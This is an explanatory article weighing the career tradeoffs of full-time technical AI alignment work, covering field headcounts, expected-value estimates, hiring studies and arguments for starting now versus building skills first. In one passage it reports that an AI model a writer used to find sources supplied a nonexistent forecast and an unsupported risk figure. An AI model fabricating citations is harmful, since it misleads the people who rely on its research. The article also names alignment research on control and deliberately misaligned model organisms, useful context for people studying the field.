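# Whether to Work Full-Time on Technical AI Alignment: The Career Tradeoffs and Why People Postpone It

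## What full-time alignment work is and what people weigh against it

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. Technical alignment work is the research and engineering that tries to solve it. This work is part of a wider field, AI safety, which also includes testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft, writing policy and running the field's organisations. Capabilities work is research and engineering that makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety.

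People usually consider alignment urgent because a very capable system with the wrong aims could make and carry out plans that leave people with little influence over the future. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, makes this argument and concludes that technical safety research may be the highest-impact job a well-suited person can take. Many capable researchers accept most of that and still work on something else. Some mean to start later, some take a different job in AI safety, and others consider the research and decide against it. Whether they are right depends largely on what the job is, and people in the field disagree about that.

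### What the researchers do

80,000 Hours places the research on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers experiment on existing models, which involves a lot of programming. Theoretical researchers prove theorems and reason about systems nobody has built yet, hoping to find properties a safe system would have and ways to check for them. Theoretical jobs are scarcer. The guide also distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and set direction, from contributors, who carry out the projects and are very often software engineers.

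*Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job posting from Anthropic, one of the AI companies developing the most advanced models, lists examples of empirical alignment work. One project is to train a language model to subvert the company's own safety techniques and see how well it succeeds. Another is to run experiments on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can tell which is right. The work also includes more routine tasks, such as writing the scripts and prompts that generate test questions.

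The posting also names research topics common across the field. Scalable oversight means supervising a model that outperforms its supervisors. Control means keeping a model harmless even if it is misaligned. "Model organisms" are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study how misalignment arises.

Rohin Shah, who leads alignment and safety research at Google DeepMind, described this style of work in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Researchers look at what is going wrong now, forecast a little about the next few models, and then do "fairly normal ML research" to fix it. His team often looks between three months and five years ahead, according to an extract in the forum post *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*. He adds that this research looks very similar to capabilities research, which helps explain why machine-learning engineers can move into it.

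The best first-hand accounts of the working week are in *What is it like doing AI safety work*, a set of interviews with ten researchers from around 2022. On days of empirical work, Alex Turner spent about six hours coding, one reading, and one or two in conversation. He split his theory days evenly between reading, writing and thinking. William Saunders, then at OpenAI, had meetings three days a week, and his team tried to keep the other two clear. Some of his experiments needed data from human contractors, so he built the interface they used and checked that they understood the task. Ethan Perez said his projects took a month of reading and talking to settle on an idea, one to six months to get it working or give up on it, and a month to write the paper. John Wentworth, a theorist, worked at a whiteboard with a colleague whose job was to keep asking for examples and clarifications. He guessed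 that this made him two to five times as productive.

The interviewers warn that the ten people they spoke to, who all stayed in the field, are not a fair sample of those who tried it. The accounts also predate coding agents, so what they say about coding is probably out of date. In *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers, tells people on a 30-hour research project to let AI tools write all of the code. Part of Turner's six hours of coding would now go to choosing experiments and working out whether to believe the results.

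### Employers and ways in

AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ alignment researchers alongside much larger staffs who build products. Nonprofits include Redwood Research, known for its work on control, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on theory. University professors run groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and much relevant academic work isn't labeled as safety research. The British government's AI Security Institute assesses the risks of advanced systems. A few researchers work independently with grant funding, some of them in shared offices in London or Berkeley.

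Alignment work has no standard entry route. 80,000 Hours thinks a strong software engineer can apply for contributor roles straight away, even without a machine learning background (some of its hiring advice dates from 2023). Most research leads have a PhD, which takes four to six years, though contributors sometimes become leads without one. Many newcomers now apply for fellowships, which fund them to do research under a mentor for some months. MATS is the best known, and the popular programmes reject nearly all applicants. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people switch from other quantitative fields in under a year, but warns that others may need several years.

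### Who counts as working on alignment

In June 2026, Chi Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) published *PSA*, a short LessWrong post disputing the common assumption that a large part of the AI safety community is trying to work out how to align superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. They had met someone who took this for granted, but as far as they knew, almost nobody was doing this work. They originally claimed in the title that almost nobody was working on alignment, but later called that title needlessly provocative and narrowed the claim to people working "directly" on "superintelligent alignment".

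Their list of those people is very short: ARC, a group called Sequent that had launched the day before, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals at universities or on their own. They class nearly everything else as indirect: capability evaluations, risk assessments, control, policy, demonstrations, and possibly the study of misalignment, which they are unsure how to class. They do not say that this is a mistake, and they both work on AI safety themselves, though not on alignment.

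*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay, gives the main reason for drawing the line there. Companies align present models largely by training them on human ratings of their answers. That works while humans can tell a good answer from a bad one, but they will not reliably be able to once the model is far more capable than they are. A commenter on *PSA* adds that researchers who aim to align current systems will drift towards methods that depend on the model being weak, because those methods offer the easiest gains.

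In the longest reply to the post, the writer rejects the headline, estimating that "a few hundred people" do direct alignment work. That is fewer than outsiders might think, but far more than almost nobody. The writer expects techniques for supervising models, understanding how training generalises and looking inside networks to keep mattering as systems grow stronger. In their view, much of the field is aiming at slightly superhuman systems and intends to fix later problems as they come. They also suggest that building model organisms, which the post would class as indirect, might be the best way to work on alignment. They still call ARC's theoretical research some of the most promising on methods that scale, and grant that incremental methods may break down if AI progress suddenly accelerates.

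Other commenters disputed the line itself. One did not see why ARC's speculative form of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) should count when interpretability research on current models does not. Another pointed out that "aligning superintelligence" can mean either finding methods that work at any level of capability or aligning only the first superintelligent systems. The second might be much easier, and it might be enough if those systems then have time to align their successors.

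Much of this disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Both sides agree that few people work on methods meant to hold at any level of capability. They disagree about how far today's results will apply to stronger systems, which nobody can test until those systems exist. Shah, whose position fits neither side neatly, told 80,000 Hours that success with current models is not much evidence about the problems that first worried him, since current models do not yet pose them. He does incremental work anyway because he expects many of the underlying difficulties to show up early enough for researchers to practise on them. So a person can accept most of the reasoning behind the post and still think an ordinary job on a company's alignment team is worth having. Someone who rejects Shah's expectation has only a handful of employers to choose from.

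### How many people do it

The size of the field matters to anyone deciding whether to join, since an extra person usually adds more where few others are working. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put the number of technical researchers at about 300. The estimate came from listing organisations and guessing how many staff at each one qualified, and the comments show how rough those guesses were. The figure for the research group Epoch fell from ten to four. A reader who checked five people listed at a Cambridge-based centre found that one already appeared under another organisation and another did not seem to work on safety. In 2023 *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* compared the same figure of about 300 with perhaps 100,000 people in capabilities research.

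The latest headcount, from 2025, is in *Safety Research & Resources*, an online summary of the field. It covers organisations that say they work on AI safety, so it misses people who do similar research in an ordinary university department or product team.

| Date | Estimate | Who it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 300, with a 90% range of 76 to 536 | Full-time equivalents working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI | 80,000 Hours |
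| 2025 | About 600 | Technical staff, in full-time equivalents, at 68 active organisations | *Safety Research & Resources* |
| 2025 | About 1,100 | The same 600 plus about 500 in governance and policy | *Safety Research & Resources* |
| Undated | "Several thousand" | People working on major AI risks, including researchers at AI companies and universities | 80,000 Hours, as reported in *Safety Research & Resources* |
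| June 2026 | "A few hundred" | Direct alignment research, incremental work included | A reply to *PSA* |

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they count different groups. The technical field probably doubled between 2022 and 2025, although the range on the 2022 figure is so wide that the actual growth could be quite different. The number of people working on the hardest version of the problem may not have doubled. Even the largest estimate is small compared with the capabilities workforce, but anyone who wants to join because "only 300 people" do this is relying on a number that is four years old and was never precise.

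### The terms of the choice

Four ideas often come up when people argue about these careers, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a machine-learning engineer at a firm that builds shopping recommendations has three options. She can join an alignment team now, spend two years training large models elsewhere before applying to one, or manage the engineers at a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

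Career capital is the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that make later work more effective. Her second option is meant to build it, but this helps alignment only if she applies afterwards and there is still useful research for her to do two years from now.

Personal fit is how well she is likely to do in a role, given her abilities and what motivates her. 80,000 Hours thinks fit probably matters more than which of these roles she picks. This is the judgement of experienced advisers, and the guide offers no data for it, but it is plausible given the interviews. Saunders liked pure coding tasks, where you build something and see whether it works, but did not enjoy deciding which of several ideas to try first. An engineer with his tastes might be much happier as a contributor than as a lead.

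Counterfactual impact is the difference she makes compared with what would have happened if she hadn't taken the role. Comparative advantage is how well a role suits her compared with her other options and with the other people who could fill it. The two are closely tied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one other engineer is the runner-up for both the alignment post and the management job. A year of her work is worth 10 points in alignment and 9 in management, and a year of his is worth 8 and 3. If she takes the alignment post and he takes the management job, they produce 13 points. If they swap, they produce 17. Her taking the alignment post therefore loses 4 points, even though she is better at alignment than he is and better at it than at management.

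Now change one assumption. The alignment team would sooner leave the post empty than hire him. If she goes into management, he gets neither job and the total is 9. If she takes the alignment post, he becomes the manager and the total is 13, so her choice of alignment now gains 4 points. Nothing about her has changed. The answer turned on who else was available and on how picky the employer was, and an applicant can rarely see either from outside. (She can ask the hiring manager how close the runner-up came. Sometimes they will tell her.)

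These terms distinguish three decisions that can look alike because in each one a capable person is not doing alignment research. Our engineer postpones if she takes the two-year job and intends to apply once she has particular skills or enough savings. She contributes in another way if she takes the management job. *PSA* is also a contribution of this kind, since it is work on AI safety outside alignment. She declines if she stays with the shopping firm because she has looked at the research and does not think it, or she, would achieve much.

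Different facts should change her mind in each case. If she is postponing, she has reason to move sooner if she learns that human researchers have less time left than she thought. If she took the management job, she should care whether good managers have become easier to find than good researchers. If she declined, she needs a research problem that she finds convincing. Postponing is the hardest of the three to check, even for her. If she sets no date or condition, two years can turn into ten, and she will have declined without ever weighing the research itself.

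## The case for starting now

The case for starting now has four premises. Advanced AI poses a serious risk, few people are working to reduce it, one more able person would make a real difference, and the best way to find out whether you are that person is to try the work. The first two are easier to defend than the third, but people should base their career decision on the third.

### How serious the risk is and how few work on it

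Forecasts of the danger from AI differ by more than a factor of ten. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, collected several while deciding on his own career. In a forecasting tournament published in 2023, superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while specialists put it at 3%. A survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers found a median of 5%. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to check these estimates against, but the argument for working on alignment can hold even if the chance is low, because a 1% chance of human extinction is still a large expected loss.

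The risk might also shrink without any newcomers, if alignment improved as fast as capabilities. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that it has improved, and that more capable models also follow their developers' specifications better, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. (The graphs are "fake" because they plot intuitions.)

On the second premise, 80,000 Hours calls the field highly neglected but still relies on the field's 2022 headcount, which had doubled by 2025 according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025). If each doubling of the field reduces risk by the same amount, one more person reduces it half as much after the doubling as before. So the premise still holds, but it is weaker than it was in 2022.

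Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, made the argument forcefully in his 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. He wrote that AI safety looked crowded and well funded from a distance, and that he had believed it was until he saw the field up close. OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman models had about seven of the company's roughly 400 people. As he understood it, OpenAI wanted to hire more but could find few great researchers who focused on the problem.

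He was just as unhappy with what people were working on. ARC's mathematical approach seemed to him too far removed from deep learning, which had advanced by experiment. He doubted that interpretability would get far enough in time. The companies planned to stretch human supervision as far as it would go and then use early AI systems to help with the rest. He thought this was the most plausible plan available, but embarrassing if it was the best the field could do. He was still optimistic that alignment could be solved. He argued that the effort so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so its failure to solve alignment is almost no evidence that the problem can't be solved.

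The essay therefore makes a narrower case for joining the field than its title suggests. If most existing work misses the hard part, another person doing the same work adds little. Aschenbrenner wanted the best machine-learning researchers to work in large, well-funded projects, using real models to test methods that might still work on superhuman ones. A reader who agrees with him has reason to be choosy about which team to join.

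### An engineer who switched

Alex Irpan worked on robotics for eight years before he moved to Google DeepMind's AI safety team in 2024. He had considered a similar move three years earlier, but then his team won the MIT Mystery Hunt, a puzzle competition whose winners must write the next one. Writing it took all of 2022, and recovering took much of 2023. So much of his delay came from the puzzle hunt, rather than from missing skills or doubts about the research.

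Several things made 2024 the right time for him to switch. He was restless, and had been on the robotics team longer than his manager. He had always cared more about how an agent learns to act than about the robot, and programs built on language models were starting to act in the world without a robot. Robotics had also turned away from reinforcement learning, the method he liked best, towards training robots to imitate people. Safety research in the early 2010s was mostly theory, which he enjoyed but doubted would ever matter, but by 2024 there was plenty of experimental work that suited him. He also reasoned that if he was serious about switching, he should do it early, because expertise takes time to rebuild.

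Someone Irpan talked to about careers gave the best reason to stay in robotics, that research rewards specialists and he already was one. He accepted that this counted against leaving, but he expected other kinds of AI to run into problems roboticists already knew, so some of what he had learned would carry over.

Calculation played a small part in his decision. He once estimated in turn how likely transformative AI is by some date, and how likely it is to have goals, to seek power, and to succeed, and ended up with about a 2% chance of disaster. He thinks a 2% risk is worth looking at. But he says he isn't "crunching the numbers of my expected utility", and that he simply finds the problem of how to build agents that choose good actions very interesting.

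Irpan also answers an objection to the second premise. The objection is that companies have a commercial reason to solve alignment without help from idealists, because customers want AI that does what they ask. He agrees that the market has solved some alignment problems this way, and he used to think releasing products to customers was the best thing for alignment. He now thinks companies will also find ways to make money while ignoring the hard problems, and that buyers want the best model too much to be careful.

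Irpan's example shows that an experienced engineer can start before he has caught up on the field, but it is weaker evidence that a new graduate can. Irpan stayed with the same employer and had savings or other support to fall back on. He also wrote the post about a month after the move, too early to know how it would turn out.

### Putting a number on one career

Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between AI safety research and starting companies and donating the profits. He estimated that he would have to donate about $5.1 million for each year of work to match what he might achieve as a researcher. For the donations, he used GiveWell, which recommends charities that save lives cheaply.

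| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | An error (see below) |
| Fall in that risk per doubling of research effort | 7% | A guess of 5–10% in a forum comment |
| Research effort by the whole field | 15,000 researcher-years | His estimate |
| His own effort | 1.7 researcher-years | 3.6 years of work from 2029, marked down for inexperience |
| Share that would not have happened without him | 30% | His judgement |
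| People at stake | 90 billion | Living people and future generations |
| Cost of saving a life by donating | $4,000 | GiveWell's range of $3,000 to $5,500 |
| Value a donation keeps if advanced AI may come soon | 74% | His weighting of three scenarios |

His estimate of the number of people at stake assumes 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity. Dividing the first by the second gives 165 billion future people. He halves this because he allows a 50% chance that civilisation would recover from an AI catastrophe, and adding the 8 billion people now alive brings the total to about 90 billion. The 7% differs from the 5% default given in his text, but he uses 7% in a comment, and it fits his published results better.

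Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is log₂(15,001.7 ÷ 15,000), or about 0.00016 of a doubling. Multiplying that by 7%, by the 0.75% risk and by his 30% share cuts the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 39 million. Across 90 billion people that is about 2,300 lives, which would cost $9.3 million to save through donations at $4,000 each. Donations lose some of their value if AI soon ends poverty or kills everyone, so the equivalent donation is $9.3 million ÷ 0.74, or $12.5 million, which is $3.5 million for each of the 3.6 years.

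That is about two-thirds of his published figure, so his spreadsheet must contain a step or a value that the post leaves out. The gap is small next to the effect of changing the inputs. These are the results of the same sum with one or two changes:

| Change | Donations needed to match a year of research |
|---|---|
| None | $3.5 million |
| Risk falls 5% per doubling | $2.5 million |
| Superforecasters' risk of 0.38% | $1.8 million |
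| 0.38% risk, and a 3% fall per doubling | $0.8 million |
| 25% risk | $116 million |
| Only the 8 billion people now alive | $310,000 |
| Only people now alive, and 0.38% risk | $160,000 |

Hazem concludes that someone would have to hold several sceptical beliefs at once to reject a career in AI safety. This is right for readers who count future generations as he does, but if only living people count, a successful founder or a very well-paid engineer could do as much good by donating. His calculation therefore depends on moral philosophy at least as much as on any fact about alignment.

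It also depends on how much risk falls per doubling, which Hazem admits nobody has measured. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* accepts that the work may be good but argues that, because nobody knows how effective it is, people early in their careers would do better to spread their bets, for instance by earning money to donate.

### What commenters disputed

The 25% in the table came from the comments on Hazem's post. Hazem had credited his 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record. A member of the group pointed out that its real figure, from 2022, was 25%, and that a January 2026 forecast Hazem cited for the arrival of advanced AI did not exist. Hazem had used an AI model to help find sources and couldn't say where the 0.75% had come from. He now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The Samotsvety member thought the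 rest looked about right, and noted that the correction strengthens the case for safety work.

Others questioned the comparison with GiveWell, since someone who believes these numbers would fund AI safety rather than malaria charities. One commenter guessed that far less than $1 million a year spent on AI safety would match $5 million to GiveWell. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* also suggests the figure could be much lower. It values 13 technical AI academics about as highly as an extra $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, or roughly $620,000 each. A commenter there thought even that overrated the alignment community, compared with improving US government policy. Hazem replied that he had chosen GiveWell to reach people who care about global poverty and doubt the risk from AI. That is reasonable, but his figure doesn't help someone already worried about AI decide whether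 to do research or fund it.

The most damaging objection was that safety research might do harm. Michael Dickens believes much past safety work sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks that even useless work is harmful because it takes up attention, and that the hard part of the job is having a positive effect at all.

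Hazem suggested assuming a 90% chance that research lowers the risk by 10% per doubling and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount, for a net fall of 8%. This is more than his original 7% because he also raised the benefit. Another commenter pointed to a model from the research group Rethink Priorities in which a small alignment project, if it has any effect, has a 70% chance of a good one. If good and bad effects are equally large, those odds reduce the $3.5 million to $1.4 million, and even odds would reduce it to zero.

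Irpan knew this argument when he moved. He mentions that safety-minded researchers produced some of the ideas behind today's commercial models, including training on human ratings. He replies that most people he meets in the field are sincere, and that aiming for safety while confused is better than not aiming for it at all. Dickens and Yudkowsky would say that a sincere person can still speed up the wrong thing. 80,000 Hours partly agrees with them, listing the risk of doing harm as the most important downside of the career. Dickens advises that nobody start until they can explain how earlier safety work did harm and how they will avoid repeating it. That might take a few weeks of reading, so someone could follow his advice and still start soon.

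### Whether a newcomer counts as an average researcher

People often state the third premise as if a newcomer would add as much as the average researcher. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* does this by dividing the whole field's effect by the number of researchers. In its middle case, 2,500 researchers together have a 50% chance of cutting the risk by 5%, which comes to about one life saved for every five minutes of work. In its cautious case, 10,000 researchers together have a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%, which comes to one life saved for every year of work.

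Dividing the total risk reduction by headcount overstates what the next person adds, even if everyone is equally good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field grows from 100 people to 1,600, and each of the four doublings removes 7 points of risk. The 1,500 newcomers remove 28 points, or about 0.019 each. The next person to join removes 0.006, a third as much, because earlier people made the easier gains. Hazem avoids this mistake by counting doublings.

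Researchers also differ in how much they produce, and when a few people produce most of the results, the median falls well below the mean. An answer to the forum question *Does EA have a model for scientific impact* therefore proposes multiplying the average contribution by the ratio of the median researcher's output to the mean. Hazem does something similar, using a 1989 study of Norwegian university staff in which the more productive half produced almost 85% of the output, so the other half averaged 0.3 of the mean. He counts a newcomer's output as 0.3 of the mean for the first two years, 0.7 for the next two and 0.8 after that.

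These multipliers are probably too generous. The Norwegians had tenure, so even the weakest had passed a selection that a newcomer hasn't faced. The real spread is also wider than output figures show if a few alignment results turn out to matter far more than the rest. If a newcomer stays at 0.1 of the average for all 3.6 years, the value of a year's research falls from $3.5 million in donations to about $740,000. If we also count only living people, it falls to about $65,000, which many software engineers could afford to give.

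Nobody knows how much researchers differ in quality. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) points out that the best-paid researchers at AI companies may earn over a hundred times as much as a typical postdoc, but aren't necessarily a hundred times better. When one person's work reaches a billion users, it is worth paying far more for a slightly better researcher. The essay's writer knows of no good way to measure researcher quality.

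That might encourage an ordinary applicant, but the essay's other main point should not. Suppose a company has the computing power to run ten large experiments at once. A top researcher gets insights from three of them, and a very good researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers barely helps, because they all learn from the same two experiments. An extra person adds most where the team still has untried directions, or where experiments need so little computing power that everyone can run their own. An applicant can ask about both before accepting an offer.

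One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* thinks a newcomer doesn't need five years of research experience to be useful, especially now that AI models can fill some of the gaps. The same commenter thinks very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research. If so, calculations based on research output leave out most of the impact of both newcomers and veterans.

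Whether or not Hazem's multipliers are generous, they support starting early. Suppose a person has five years left in which their research could matter. If they start today, they produce 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.8, or 2.8 years of an average researcher's work. If they first spend two years in another job that teaches them nothing relevant, they produce 1.3. If that job prepares them exactly as well as two years in alignment would have, they skip the slow start and produce 2.2, which is still less than if they had started today. Waiting produces more only if they learn the work faster elsewhere. Over twenty years, a modest advantage in learning could easily make up for the two lost years, so the argument is strongest for people who think time is short.

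### Trying the work

All of this leaves a person unsure how good they would be at alignment research, and given the fourth premise, that uncertainty is a reason to start. Suppose an engineer's present job does half as much good as an average alignment researcher's, and she has a 10% chance of being five times as good as that researcher and a 90% chance of being only a fifth as good. If she moves and stays regardless, she can expect to do 0.68 times as much good a year as the average researcher. If she tries it for a year and goes back unless she turns out to be excellent, she can expect to do 0.95 times as much in every year after the first. The numbers are invented, but the trial does better because she can go back. Irpan made a move like this and says it may not be permanent.

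80,000 Hours suggests smaller tests that a person can try before changing jobs. Google DeepMind's safety team once said it would probably want to interview someone who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic said the same of anyone who could, in a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. For theoretical work, a person might spend 10 to 100 hours reading about a problem, then the same amount of time trying to come up with ideas about it. The two engineering tests predate coding agents, and passing them with an agent's help now shows less about programming skill and more about whether a person can tell when a result is wrong.

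These tests can mislead in both directions. Research is slow, and a first project can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the person. 80,000 Hours also warns that enjoyment often comes only after some expertise, so a dull first month is weak evidence of a poor fit. Its advice only partly supports the fourth premise. It thinks the best test of fit for many people is a job as a machine-learning engineer outside safety, which lets them try out the skills but postpones the alignment work itself.

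## The case for building skills first

Someone who starts alignment research before they are much good at it needs an experienced researcher to supervise them, and experienced researchers are scarce. People who advise building skills first think the supervisor's time can be worth more than what a beginner produces. They expect newcomers to do more in the end if they get good somewhere else first and arrive ready to work alone.

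By Hazem's estimates of how quickly newcomers improve, a person who starts today will produce more over five years than one who first spends two years in an equally instructive job. The difference is 0.6 years of an average researcher's work. But the estimates include only the newcomer's own output, not the work her supervisor gives up to train her. If he produces as much as three average researchers and loses a tenth of his time to her for two years, that lost work also comes to 0.6 years, and the two plans are equal.

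A tenth may be too high. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan (2024) say in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, which would come to less than 0.1 over the two years. A junior employee usually needs more than that, because someone also has to check their code and help them decide what to do next. But a senior researcher can take on only a few people, so a newcomer who isn't ready may take the place of someone better, and that may matter more than the hours.

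Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave another reason to wait in an interview recorded in May 2026. He thinks someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be 10 or even 100 times as able to help as a new graduate. Meanwhile, the work loses value each year as AI gets more attention. It follows that a person should keep preparing for as long as another year raises their ability by a larger percentage than it lowers the value of the work. That favours waiting for many students, who improve fast, and going now for established engineers, who don't. (His multiples are guesses, and they describe government careers. Ten years of practice might do less for a researcher.)

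### Why employers want people who need little supervision

The most complete evidence that supervision is scarce comes from interviews that John Teichman conducted in the last quarter of 2025 for MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship. He interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, for-profit safety firms and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical work.

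Teichman attributes the hiring problem to a shortage of senior people. Many talented juniors want to join, but each senior researcher can mentor only so many before the mentoring gets worse. More funding doesn't fix this, because an organisation that grows too fast overloads its senior staff. Organisations therefore look for people who can work independently and contribute almost immediately. They have little room for hiring mistakes, so they trust their own or a colleague's experience of working with a candidate most, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications.

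Ordinary academic references are not much help because "every professor says their students are brilliant." Some interviewees wanted fellowship mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. Research taste is the ability to pick promising questions and scope them well without guidance. Others said a three-month fellowship project was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. A few wanted a four-week trial purely for hiring, because they could then screen four or five times as many people.

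These are one interviewer's impressions, from organisations that MATS chose, and MATS benefits if employers think fellowships are useful. Still, Teichman reported the complaint about three-month projects, which applies to programmes like MATS. He also found exceptions to the general pattern in some large organisations, where senior staff had time to supervise but internal headcount limits prevented hiring.

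His findings also complicate plans to build skills elsewhere, because if employers rely on references from researchers they know, two years at an unrelated firm could make someone better at the job without making them easier to hire. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* describes 13 professionals, averaging 15 years' experience, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. They came from law, policy, operations and other fields as well as technology, so their trouble wasn't only a lack of research skill.

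### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

How long and where to prepare depends on the kind of researcher a person wants to be. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), an earlier MATS study, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people and sorted researchers into three types.

Iterators run experiments quickly and let each result guide the next. Ethan Perez is the main example. Connectors link theory to experiment and come up with new research agendas, as Paul Christiano and Alex Turner have. Amplifiers know enough to do useful research, but they contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating. Few researchers fit one type exactly, and the differences fade with experience.

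yams and colleagues found that demand varied by employer:

| Employer or funder | Whom they most wanted in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Experienced Iterators, then Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators, then machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers, then Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators, then Connectors |
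| University groups | Iterators, with more interest in Connectors than companies or small organisations had |

Small organisations had little need for another Connector because their founder was usually one. One interviewee said there were "a lot of 'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas".

Iterators and Amplifiers can do much of their training outside the field. Almost all Iterators had already proved themselves elsewhere, often as fast engineers, though an outsider might still need six months or more to learn the specifics. Amplifiers mostly learn from ordinary management jobs. This is harder for Connectors, because people only get better at reasoning about AI safety by doing a lot of it, preferably in argument with others who work on it. An aspiring Connector who builds skills elsewhere first may practise the wrong ones. Because its research phase lasted only ten weeks,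 MATS preferred applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there".

Commenters disputed how much the rankings mean. One said that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a good objection, since the interviews couldn't pick up demand from organisations that didn't exist yet. Another worried that each additional Iterator in the same research direction would add less. The first author replied that many interviewees wanted something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors, and that a lack of managers limited hiring more than a lack of experiments to run. A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team agreed that managers were its most important hire, and added that research engineers mattered more than the study suggested.

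### What changed between the two studies

yams and colleagues began by checking a popular claim, that AI safety mainly lacks research leaders. They found it only partly true, and mostly true of mid-sized organisations. Less than two years later, the shortage of senior people was Teichman's central finding.

AI tools have probably made the shortage worse. Teichman's interviewees said senior engineers get more out of coding agents because they notice badly designed code and tell the agent how to fix it. Junior engineers often accept the agent's code and build tangled programs that somebody later has to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Agents have improved a lot in the year since those interviews, so this may happen sooner. Better agents may also need less correction, which would help juniors, but the interviews don't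 show which effect is larger.

The skills in demand have moved in the same direction. Teichman wrote in a comment that AI companies still want Iterators but expect AI to take over much of that work within a few years. They now look for Iterators with exceptional research taste, or people who are part Iterator and part Connector. Most of the technical organisations he interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years.

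He also thought research taste was the most essential of the scarce skills and the hardest to teach. The other scarce skills employers wanted were more ordinary, such as deeper machine-learning training and the ability to find one's way around a large shared codebase, coordinate with other teams, and judge whether a piece of code needs to last a day or several years. At AI companies, putting safety methods into products is a separate job from researching them. It takes senior engineering skill, because a fix that reduces harmful answers mustn't make the model worse at coding or following instructions. The companies mostly give these jobs to their existing engineers. In governance, the main gap was direct experience of government.

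When a reader asked whether anyone had checked the 2024 study's predictions, Teichman said they hadn't done so formally, but thought the past suggested such forecasts were "directionally correct, but subject to change". That is a weak basis for a long training plan, because employers who expect to want Connectors may change their minds during the two years someone spends becoming one. Judgement about which projects to pursue and the ability to manage people look like safer skills to build, because employers valued them in both 2024 and 2025.

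### How much experience is enough

Outside technical research, employers often ask for less preparation than newcomers fear. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), by Benjamin Todd and a colleague, reports responses from 38 leaders of organisations working on AI safety. Several thought that someone talented, or with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI from a short course or fellowship to get hired. They made an exception for technical research, which matches what MATS heard.

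In the survey reported by 80,000 Hours, the programmes employers mentioned most were BlueDot's courses, followed by the Talos Fellowship, MATS, the Centre for the Governance of AI's fellowships, ERA in Cambridge and Pivotal. They also recommended start-ups as a place to learn engineering and operations, and strongly urged applicants to publish their work. They found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. The list includes no technical researchers, but this is only weak evidence that they are easy to find, because the survey covered the whole field and 80,000 Hours doesn't report how many respondents gave each answer.

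In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers again wanted people who could lead work without much help. They didn't insist on experience in AI safety, which few people have. Years of good work in another field or a few impressive projects could be enough if the applicant had also thought seriously about the risks. BlueDot concludes that the biggest barrier for capable people is a lack of context, but this conclusion deserves somewhat less weight because BlueDot recommends its own course as the remedy.

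*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviewed about three years of published evidence and similarly found many junior people, few senior ones, and a particular shortage of research managers. It relies heavily on MATS and BlueDot for these findings, so it doesn't add much independent support. It also makes the useful point that someone can manage researchers well without being a great researcher.

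### Whether consultancies could supply the skills

A newcomer would have less reason to spend years becoming a skilled machine-learning engineer if organisations could hire such engineers by the hour. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, looked for them in IT consultancies. They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine-learning consulting, with about 3.27 million employees in total. From LinkedIn profiles, they estimated that 1,121 of those employees could do technical machine-learning research, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165.

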